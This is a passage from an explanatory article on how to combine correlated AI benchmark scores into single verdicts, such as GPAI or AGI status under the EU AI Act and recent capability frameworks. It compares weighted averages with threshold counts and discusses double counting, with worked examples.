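# Combining correlated measures of AI capability without counting the same ability twice

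## From several test scores to one verdict

AI developers, researchers and regulators test what an AI system can do by giving it tasks such as programming exercises, exam questions, long documents to read or office work with many steps. A standard set of such tasks, with a fixed way of scoring them, is called a benchmark. A single system may be tested on dozens of benchmarks, but the people who use the results often want one answer, such as whether the system is "general-purpose", whether it is among the most capable in the world, or whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Combining many scores into one answer requires a rule, and there are several rival rules. Choosing among them is hard because test scores are usually correlated. Systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so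 a system with one strong ability can look as if it had many.

### The vocabulary

An *indicator* is one measured quantity, usually a test score, that testers take as a sign of a capability. The capability itself is a *dimension*, though some authors prefer "domain". The two are easy to confuse. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluators who confuse the quality they care about with the formula used to measure it can no longer ask whether the formula suits the purpose. Truong and Koyejo's Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2025), gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that tests only factual recall and so does not measure reasoning. Testers can use several indicators for one dimension, such as three different sets of coding exercises. An indicator can also draw on more than one dimension, since a mathematics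 problem set within a page of prose requires some reading.

A *threshold* is a score fixed in advance as sufficient, and a system that reaches it makes a *threshold crossing*. A *combination rule* is a formula or procedure that turns several indicators into one score or verdict. Under a *compensatory rule*, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. The decathlon uses such a rule, since the athlete with the most points over ten events wins and a good sprint can make up for a poor javelin throw.

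A *gate* removes that possibility by setting a minimum that a system must reach on some indicator before its other scores count. Testers set a *requirement gate* when they consider a capability indispensable, as when driving examiners check a candidate's eyesight before the drive. They set a *screening gate* only to save money, skipping the expensive tests if a cheap early one shows a system to be weak. They can do this whether or not the skill in the cheap test is indispensable.

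Statisticians faced the same task earlier when ranking countries on qualities such as competitiveness or innovation. They merge several measurements into one number, called a "composite indicator". The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It separately covers adding scores, multiplying them, and "non-compensatory" methods, in which a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another. It also compares how countries rank on one technology index under different methods.

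*Correlation* needs a little more care. Truong and Koyejo describe the result of any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each test item. One set of software tasks in their book, SWE-bench Verified, gives a table of 134 systems by 500 tasks. The columns can equally stand for whole tests, and a correlation compares two columns. To calculate it for tests A and B, one first restates each system's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that test (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores spread). Then one multiplies each system's two figures together and averages the products over all N systems:

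$$r_{AB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{iA}\, z_{iB}$$

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. At 1, the scores rise together along a straight line. At 0, a straight-line forecast from one test does not help predict the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one test that such a forecast accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81%. Because the sum runs over systems, a correlation describes a pair of tests across a group of systems and cannot be calculated from one system's scores. A system that scores 80 on both tests might come from a group in which the two scores are closely correlated or from one in which they are uncorrelated.

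### Why a law needs a single verdict

A researcher can publish twenty scores without combining them. Carro and colleagues point out that a ranking by one number is easy to act on, but that knowing when and why a system fails is often much more important. A regulator has less freedom to keep the scores separate, because a legal duty either applies to a company or does not.

The European Union's AI Act contains two such yes-or-no classifications. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions with the 2026 changes marked. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they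 reach the market. A company that provides a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

Article 51 then classifies a GPAI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of the basic paperwork, unless the model is in this class. The Commission's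 AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines.

In practice the Act relies heavily on training computation as a stand-in for capability. Under Article 51(2), as reproduced in *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider whose model exceeds this threshold may contest the presumption by arguing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission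 can also decide on its own to classify a model as posing systemic risk, after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. The criteria in the excerpt published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya include benchmark results, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

The EU's regulation amending the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of smaller companies to Article 3, but it does not change the definitions of GPAI models and high-impact capabilities, Article 51 or Annex XIII. The 10^25 threshold therefore remains, despite some criticism. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex in April, reported that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably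 pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission can still change the figure and add benchmarks.

A compute threshold needs no combination rule, because it uses one number. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. The thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality". Somebody has to decide how to combine the benchmarks, but the articles give no formula. The wording also leaves unclear whether a model has high-impact capabilities when it equals the leaders in everything, in most things or in one dangerous thing. For a decision under Annex XIII, the recital calls for an "overall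 assessment" of criteria as different as autonomy and customer numbers, but gives no weights.

The definition of a GPAI model has a similar gap, since it gives no number for "significant" or "wide range". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes testing for generality directly. It quotes the shortcut in recital 98, which says that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learned by self-supervision from a large amount of data. A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks.

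### Three senses of double counting

Critics often object that a combined score counts the same thing twice. This objection can mean three different things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The complaint that a score counts the same ability twice can be about weight. Suppose an assessor averages six test scores because all six skills seem equally important, but three of the tests turn out to measure one ability. That ability then makes up half the average, although nobody decided it should. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the assessor meant to value. An employer hiring a programmer may be happy for programming to make up half the score.

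Counting the same ability twice can mean counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that 90% of the systems with a certain capability pass a test for it, and that 30% of the systems without it also pass, through luck or tricks that happen to work on that test. A pass is then three times as likely from a system with the capability, so by Bayes' rule it triples the odds that the system has it. An assessor who started at odds of 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%) moves to even odds. Now suppose the system passes a second test of the same quality. If the two tests err independently, 81% of the capable systems pass both and only 9% of the others do, so the two passes together multiply the original odds by nine, to 3 to 1 (a probability of 75%). But if the second test is a copy of the first, every system that passes one passes both. The percentages stay at 90 and 30, and the assessor should stay at even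 odds because the second pass adds no evidence.

The tests' errors need to be independent only among systems that have the capability and, separately, among systems that lack it. The tests can still correlate across all systems, and good tests of the same capability should, because capable systems tend to pass both and the rest tend to fail both. In a group where half the systems have the capability, the two independent tests just described correlate at about 0.38, but the assessor is still right to multiply by nine.

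Finally, the complaint about double counting can concern *breadth*, the number of distinct capabilities a system has. An assessor who uses the number of passed tests to measure breadth will overstate it if several of the tests reflect a single capability. This error is separate from confidence, since one can be certain that a system passed three tests and still be wrong that it has three capabilities. Reweighting does not fix the error either. Giving each of three overlapping tests a third of the usual weight corrects the average, but the number of passes is still three. New questions on an ability already tested can be useful evidence because they reduce the effect of luck, but they add nothing to breadth.

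A high correlation between two scores should make an assessor suspect double counting, but it does not prove it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age, and nobody would merge them into one trait. Similarly, a developer with more computing power and data may release a model that is better at both translation and arithmetic, even if practice in one would never have helped the other. The two scores would then correlate strongly across systems, but an assessor who merged them for that reason would understate the breadth of a system that is good at both, because it has two separate capabilities. Determining whether two scores measure the same ability requires further evidence, such as whether training a system on one task alone improves it at the other.

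### The six-test example

The rules can be compared by applying them to the same invented scores. A system takes six tests, each scored from 0 to 100 with a pass mark of 60.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 80 |
| Repairing code | 78 |
| Mathematics | 75 |
| Reading | 70 |
| Long-task planning | 40 |
| Memory | 20 |

Many other systems have taken the same tests. Across that group, we assume that scores for writing code, repairing code and mathematics correlate at 0.9 with each other, and that every other pair of tests has a correlation of zero. The zeros are artificial, chosen to confine the overlap to those three tests. An assessor who knows a system's score for writing code can then forecast its mathematics score quite well, but can't use it to improve a straight-line forecast of its reading or memory score.

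Assessors could disagree about how broad this system is. One who counts tasks can point out that writing code, repairing code and solving mathematics problems are different jobs, and that Article 3(63) uses the phrase "distinct tasks". One who counts abilities can reply that the system may have shown one skill three times and reading once. The correlation of 0.9 doesn't show which of them is right, for the reason the example of the schoolchildren's shoes suggests. They would also have to agree on how to treat the memory score of 20. One might treat it as a single gap among six, and another as a failure that good code should not offset.

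## Adding up weighted scores

The most familiar combination rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If $x_i$ is a system's score on test $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that test, the total is

$$S = \sum_{i} w_i\, x_i, \qquad \sum_{i} w_i = 1$$

In the six-test example, an assessor who sees no reason to favour any test weights them equally, so the total is a plain mean. The six scores add up to 363, which gives a mean of 60.5, and the system passes by half a point. The two coding tests and mathematics exceed the pass mark by a combined 53 points, and reading exceeds it by 10. Planning and memory fall short by a combined 60 points. The surplus of 63 points just covers this shortfall, and most of the surplus comes from the three tests that correlate at 0.9.

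### The case for adding

A sum uses all the information in the scores. If the system's planning score rose from 40 to 58, the mean would rise by three points, but an assessor who recorded only passes and failures would see no change. A small change in one score also changes the total only slightly, so a lucky answer can't add a whole capability. A small difference can still decide whether the system passes overall, but there is only one pass mark where this can happen instead of six.

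Averaging also reduces the effect of luck. If chance moves each of the six scores independently with a standard deviation of 6 points, the mean has a standard deviation of 6/√6, or about 2.4 points.

The weights also limit how much any one test can contribute. Raising the score for writing code from 80 to a perfect 100 would add only 3.3 points to the mean. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can replace them and recalculate.

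### Ten dimensions at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum to measure how close AI is to human-level general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification that psychologists built from decades of human test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying traits behind the correlations among many tests. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom.

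Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten dimensions and gave each one 10 points out of 100. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Dimension (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
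| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, understanding others' beliefs, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures in later sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
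| Vision | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, comparing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

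These scores describe AI in 2025. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for *A Definition of AGI* gave the same two totals and listed no newer model. Newer models may do better on adaptation, a one-point subtest in the reasoning dimension on which GPT-5 scored zero. It measures the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. The paper relates this subtest to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a proprietary software setup and 62.7% with the standard one. Even if that skill carried over fully to the adaptation subtest, the model would gain only one point there.

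The total also changes less smoothly than the general argument for adding scores suggests, because most of the points depend on pass marks. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a factual quiz, so a small improvement near that line can add four points, while a large improvement far from it can add none. On the puzzles that test induction, a system at the 50th percentile of human test-takers earns the same single point as one at the 89th. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks. A high score on one can't make up for a low score on another, although the system can make up for missing both points by doing well in mathematics.

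Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the label AGI for a score of 100, which requires full marks in every dimension. The weights therefore don't affect whether a system qualifies, only how far from AGI it appears to be. If a regulator used the same sum with a pass mark of 60, strong dimensions could make up for weak ones, and the choice of weights could decide whether a system passed.

### How fixed shares handle extra subtests

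A plain mean is easy to inflate. If the assessor in the six-test example added a third coding test and the system scored 79 on it, the mean would rise from 60.5 to 63.1, even though the system had shown no new ability.

Now suppose the assessor groups the coding tests into one dimension, then gives coding, mathematics, reading, planning and memory 20% each. With two coding tests, the coding score is 79 and the total is 56.8, a fail. Adding the third test leaves the total at 56.8. The extra test gives better evidence about coding without increasing coding's weight.

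Hendrycks and colleagues nest their subtests in this way and also cap scores inside the dimensions. Within general knowledge, science covers physics, chemistry and biology. A system counts as knowing a subject if it earns the top grade in the subject's Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. Knowing one subject earns one point, and knowing two or more earns two. The researchers explain that they want to test for an appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. They apply the same cap to five subjects in social science and four in history. A system that earns the top grade in all twelve subjects therefore gets six points, the same as one that does so in only two subjects from each group.

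### Overlap between dimensions

Giving each dimension a fixed share of the weight does not prevent double counting when two dimensions partly measure the same ability. In the five-dimension version of the six-test example, coding and mathematics correlate at 0.9 but still have 40% of the weight between them.

*A Definition of AGI* contains several overlaps of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues link the mathematics dimension and the reasoning dimension's deduction subtest to the same narrow ability in CHC theory, "general sequential reasoning". They note that advanced mathematics problems require reasoning as well as mathematical skill, and that questions about other people's beliefs require reasoning and knowledge. Their sample science questions include calculating the acidity of a solution, which takes some mathematics. Arithmetic earns points under mathematics and again under speed.

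*A Definition of AGI* corrects for one overlap by hand. Reading tests already measure some working memory for text, and hearing tests some working memory for sound. Partly for this reason, the paper gives four of the ten working-memory points to images, two each to text and sound, and two to tasks that combine them. This changes only the split within working memory, which still counts for 10% of the total score, as reading and hearing each do.

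Overlap can lower a score as well as raise it. GPT-4 could not perceive images or process sound, so it scored zero for vision, for hearing, and on the eight working-memory points that involve images, sounds or a mixture of inputs. These account for 28 of the 73 points it missed, and they have much the same cause. Reading the total as a count of missing abilities would therefore overstate how many GPT-4 lacked.

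There is some protection in the ceilings. If mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning turned out to be one ability, it would have 20% of the total, however many tests an assessor used for it. But a ceiling on points doesn't limit a test's influence on how systems rank. In the six-test example, suppose that scores on every test are equally spread and restate them in standard deviations, so that each has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The variance of the sum is then the six variances plus twice the correlation of each related pair:

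$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{6} z_i\right) = 6 + 2\,(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 11.4$$

The two coding tests and mathematics together have half the weight but produce 74% of the variance in the total across systems (8.4 of 11.4).

### Why the weights are equal

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and to avoid assuming that abilities matter as much in AI systems as they do in people. In people, on-the-spot reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests well, but they point out that this need not hold for AI. They describe the 10% weights as reflecting "agnosticism" about which abilities matter more.

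This is a good reason not to copy human weights, but a weaker reason to weight these ten dimensions equally, because how much each ability counts then depends on how abilities are divided into dimensions. The framework treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate dimensions, which together make up 20% of the score. If an assessor merged them and weighted the resulting nine dimensions equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61 with the same test results. CHC theory classifies abilities but doesn't specify how much each should count towards AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whether a system qualifies as AGI under a given definition depends largely on hidden choices of this sort, such as which tasks count and which humans serve as the comparison.

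Other papers divide the same theory differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to the average of four cognitive domains and half to a single sensory and motor domain. A system with full marks in all four cognitive domains but none for sensory and motor skills would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten dimensions to two, acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. The reduction was meant to keep a mathematical model manageable, not to grade AI systems, but an assessor who used it with equal weights would make each dimension half of the total score.

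Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a sum can hide a serious failure, since a system that cannot store memories could still score 90. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reuses their subtest scores in an average that penalises such gaps.

### Weights for central abilities

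In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights because some abilities matter more than others. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing new can't build on its experience. Equal weights treat both failures the same, at ten points each. Reynolds also argues that equal weights aren't neutral, because using them amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally.

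The alternative is to give more weight to central abilities. An ability may be central because others develop from it, because losing it would damage performance elsewhere, or because improving it makes the whole system more reliable. Measuring this properly would require experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability and record what happens to the rest. Until such experiments exist for AI, Reynolds would start from human data and calculate each weight as

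$$w_i = \lambda\,\tilde{g}_i + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{s}_i, \qquad 0.6 \le \lambda \le 0.9$$

The first term uses the ability's *g*-loading, which measures how closely it is related to *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from people's results across many tests. The second term is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on this one. Each term is a share that adds up to 1 over the ten dimensions, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

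Reynolds's illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, and 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing. Vision and hearing get 8% each, memory storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. Applying these weights to the scores in the table raises GPT-4 from 27 to 29.8 and GPT-5 from 57 to 63.9. Reynolds recommends publishing both the weighted and equally weighted scores, and treats a gap of more than ten points as a sign of an uneven system and a gap of five or less as suggesting that equal weighting did no harm. GPT-5's gap of 6.9 falls between these thresholds.

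The illustrative weights do little to address the complaint that prompted them. A system that lacks memory storage but has full marks in everything else scores 90 under equal weights. Under the illustrative weights it scores 93, and a system that lacks only speed scores 94. The two failures Reynolds considers so different are therefore one point apart, and lacking memory storage lowers the score by less than it did under equal weights. This is partly because Reynolds regards storage and retrieval as one broad human ability and divides its weight between them. But even together they get only 14%, compared with 20% under equal weights.

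The proposal is also likely to make double counting worse. An ability has a high *g*-loading because it correlates with many other abilities, so weighting by *g*-loading gives the most weight to the abilities that overlap most. In the six-test example, the assessor could measure how central each test is by its correlation with the sum of all six standardised scores. That correlation is 0.83 for each coding test and for mathematics, and 0.30 for each of the other three. Weighting the tests in proportion to these correlations raises the three related tests' share of the total weight from 50% to 74%, and the system's score from 60.5 to 68.6. Those three tests then account for 96% of the variance in the total across systems.

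Reynolds's weights raise the combined share of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning from 40% of the total under equal weights to 52%. If a single underlying ability accounts for much of a model's performance in all four, the new weights count that ability more heavily than equal weights did. The loadings come from people, not AI systems, so the actual effect depends on whether the same abilities overlap in both.

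Supporting many other abilities is not in itself a reason to give an ability extra weight, because its effect on the others is already in their scores. Suppose that each one-point gain in reasoning, on a scale of 0 to 100, also brings half a point in mathematics. Under equal weights, the total rises by 0.10 points through reasoning and 0.05 through mathematics. Under the illustrative weights, it rises by 0.14 and 0.065, or about 0.2 in all, which is twice what a nominal 10% share would add.

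Weights from principal components favour the tests most closely related to a single common ability. That is still reasonable for an assessor who wants to estimate that ability, but one who wants to measure breadth would need to give those tests less weight.

Reynolds admits that the human loadings are correlations and don't establish causes, and plans to add a third term to the formula once researchers can run the experiments on AI systems. Those experiments could also help detect double counting. If developers weakened a model's mathematical ability and its coding score fell by the same amount, the two scores would probably depend on a shared ability.

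## Counting how many thresholds are crossed

An assessor can also turn each score into a pass or a fail and count the passes. If $t_i$ is the pass mark on test $i$, the count is

$$C = \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_i \ge t_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The system qualifies if it collects at least a required number of passes, which the assessor sets in advance. In the six-test example, the system passes writing code, repairing code, mathematics and reading, and fails planning and memory, so its count is four of six. It qualifies if the assessor requires four passes and not if the assessor requires five. Three of its four passes come from the tests that correlate at 0.9.

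### The case for counting

A count is easy to explain. A company can work out its own result from a list of pass marks, and if its system falls short, the company can see which tests the system failed.

Counting also doesn't require the measures to share a scale. Suppose the planning test gives the length, in minutes, of the longest task a system can complete. To average this with percentages, an assessor has to convert it, and the average depends on the conversion chosen. Going from 30 minutes to an hour is one doubling, and so is going from 8 hours to 16, but in minutes the second gain is 16 times as large. With a threshold of one hour, the same systems pass whether the assessor measures in minutes or in doublings.

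The other attraction of counting is that one extreme score can't decide the result, because points above the pass mark add nothing. A system that scored 100 on both coding tests and mathematics but 25 on everything else would have a mean of 62.5, enough to pass under an average, but it would have only three passes. Counting is still a compensatory rule, as averaging is, because a pass in reading makes up for a fail in memory.

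The drawback is that somebody has to justify every pass mark. If the mark for memory were 20 instead of 60, the system in the example would have five passes.

### A protocol for general-purpose models

Burden and colleagues suggest either counting the thresholds a model crosses or taking an average to decide whether it is a GPAI model under the AI Act. In their protocol, assessors first specify the model being tested, the kinds of input and output it handles, and any tools it may use, since a calculator or web search can raise its performance considerably. They then exclude models that can't take instructions for varied tasks.

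The assessors test the remaining models on four dimensions:

- attention and search, the ability to find what matters in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, which covers understanding ideas and putting them into words
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues chose these from an existing list of 14 abilities, which also includes navigation, memory and social interaction. They left out physical skills, for example, because a model can do many demanding tasks without them. They accept that other selections would be defensible. A model that works in several media, such as text and speech, needs to show competence in only one.

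The assessors get a level for each dimension from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to replace percentages of correct answers. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of an ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of the questions by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with their consensus at an average of 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

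To find a model's level in, say, logical reasoning, the researchers sort the questions by how much logic they demand. At each level they keep only the questions that demand no more than that of anything else, so that a failure is less likely to come from some harder requirement. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success at demand } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s(d-a)}}$$

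Here $s$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder, and $a$, the model's level, is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. A level of 4 therefore means the model has an even chance on questions of demand 4, not that it has mastered them. In practice, Zhou and colleagues use the area under the curve as the level, which is usually about equal to $a$.

The results for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B show the advantage of levels over percentages. On the 3,785 questions that the researchers kept to measure knowledge of natural science, it answered 62% correctly and had a level of 4.3. If they had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its level would still have been 4.3. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that *Nature* published the study in April 2026.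 It attributes contradictory claims about whether AI can reason to tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

Next, the assessors set a pass mark. Burden and colleagues tried several and found that a level of 4 matched intuitions about which models are general-purpose, but they leave the choice to the authorities. The researchers would also like to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 10 could answer a question at level 1 and one in 1,000 a question at level 3. Confirming level 5 directly would take around 100,000 participants, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. Counting thresholds doesn't require a common scale, but using the same pass mark in every dimension does, because level 4 in attention has to be about as demanding as level 4 in reasoning. Zhou and colleagues designed the rubrics to achieve this, and human data would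 show how well they succeeded.

Finally, the assessors decide how many passes to require. Burden and colleagues mention two or more as an example, and later suggest at least three of four because even the best models have an occasional blind spot. But they also describe the four dimensions as a minimum set that they consider necessary for a GPAI model, which is hard to reconcile with either rule. If all four are necessary, a model that lacks one should not qualify, however well it does on the rest.

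Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above this compute threshold may still fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and one below it may fall inside. The Commission does not currently count the dimensions on which a model crosses a threshold, but such a count could be useful for these exceptions.

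### Six votes for four dimensions

Burden and colleagues count six things instead of four when they illustrate the counting rule. They split comprehension and expression into separate scales for understanding and producing language, and split reasoning into logical and quantitative scales. Attention and conceptualisation have one scale each. Their chart shows what happens when a model must pass anywhere from one to all six scales. The accompanying text describes the rule as "at least N out of 5 domains", although N runs from 1 to 6.

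The slip in the text is trivial, but counting scales instead of dimensions gives language and reasoning more weight. They would have half the votes if each dimension had one, but they have four of the six votes when each scale has one. A model could then meet a requirement of four passes through language and reasoning without passing attention or conceptualisation, whereas it would fail a requirement of three dimensions out of four. Requiring five of the six scales would also rule it out, since five passes have to come from at least three dimensions.

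Before counting, an assessor who returns to four votes needs a rule for deciding whether a model has passed a dimension that is divided into scales. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and a model reaches 4.3 in logical reasoning but 3.8 in quantitative reasoning. It passes the dimension if one scale is enough, or if the assessor averages the two (4.05), but fails if it must pass both.

### What correlation does to a count

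The division into scales is visible on paper. Correlation can have a similar effect even when every item on the list looks separate.

Suppose that half of all systems pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that a system passes all three is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. Now suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that each pair has a correlation of ρ. The chance of passing two particular tests is

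$$P_2 = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 43% when ρ is 0.9. The chance of passing all three follows from this. Because the pass mark is the midpoint of a symmetrical distribution, passing all three is exactly as likely as failing all three. Adding and subtracting the overlaps between the tests then gives

$$P_3 = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{3\arcsin\rho}{4\pi}$$

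At a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 39%, about three times the figure for independent tests.

The same calculation works for the group of systems in the six-test example, if half of them pass each test.

| Passes required | Share qualifying if all six tests are independent | Share qualifying if three tests correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 66% | 59% |
| 4 of 6 | 34% | 41% |
| 5 of 6 | 11% | 21% |
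| 6 of 6 | 2% | 5% |

The average system has three passes in both columns, so correlation doesn't change the average. Instead, systems that are good at the shared skill tend to pass all three related tests, and the others tend to fail all three. This makes a strict requirement easier to meet and a lenient one harder. It also changes what the count is evidence of, because 84% of systems with at least four passes have passed all three related tests, compared with 32% if the tests were independent.

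An assessor who looked only at passes and fails would underestimate how much the tests overlap. When half the systems pass each test, a correlation of 0.9 between scores becomes 0.71 between passes, because two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

ADeLe levels can overlap because some of the same questions are used to calculate them. A question that demands level 4 in both logical reasoning and conceptualisation, and no higher level in any other ability, counts towards both, so one right answer raises two levels. If a model gets it wrong because of weak logic, its measured level in conceptualisation falls too. Zhou and colleagues found that the demands for these two abilities correlate strongly across the questions in their collection. Both abilities are among the four dimensions in the GPAI protocol. They point out that the correlation reflects the benchmarks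 they drew on. Some questions demand much of one ability and little of the other, and a later version of ADeLe could include more of them.

### What a pass mark hides

A count of passes does not record how far each score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 60 on each of six tests, a system that scores 60 on four and 0 on two has four passes and a mean of 40. A system that scores 100 on three and 59 on three has three passes and a mean of 79.5. If four passes are required, only the first system qualifies.

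An assessor can recover some of the lost detail by adding a middle grade. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* grades each domain 0, 0.5 or 1 before averaging. If a score between 30 and 59 earned half a pass, the system in the six-test example would score 4.5 instead of 4, and its planning score of 40 would count for more than its memory score of 20. But the assessor would have to justify two thresholds on each test and assume that partial ability is worth exactly half of full ability.

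A count has six pass marks and a mean has only one, but which is more vulnerable to luck depends on where the scores lie. Suppose the six scores in the example are the system's true levels, and luck moves each result independently with a standard deviation of 6 points. Every score is at least 10 points from its pass mark, so on a retest the system would again have four passes about 94% of the time. Its mean is only half a point above the mark and would fall below 60 about 42% of the time. For a system with a true level of 61 on every test, the mean would reach 60 in 66% of retests, but the system would get four or more passes in only 47%.

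Scores close to a pass mark also invite manipulation. A developer may prefer that its model not count as general-purpose, because the label brings legal duties. Suppose a model needs three scores of at least 4 to qualify, and its levels are 4.5, 4.3, 4.02 and 3.5. Lowering the 4.02 by 0.03 would be enough to avoid the label. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a threshold are hard to deal with and that developers could exploit them. Zhou and colleagues add that a dishonest provider could use the published rubrics to choose which questions its model should get wrong, and so produce a believable profile. Averages have a threshold too, but lowering an average noticeably would take a loss of more than a few hundredths of a level in one dimension.

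### Counting in poverty measurement

Economists have developed counting rules further than AI researchers have, for deciding who is poor when poverty means more than a low income. Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a rule with two kinds of cut-off. One applies within each dimension and determines whether a person is deprived in it. The other applies across dimensions and determines whether the person has enough deprivations to be poor. If $g_{ij}$ is 1 when person $i$ is deprived in dimension $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of the dimension, the person's deprivation score is

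$$c_i = \sum_{j} w_j\, g_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

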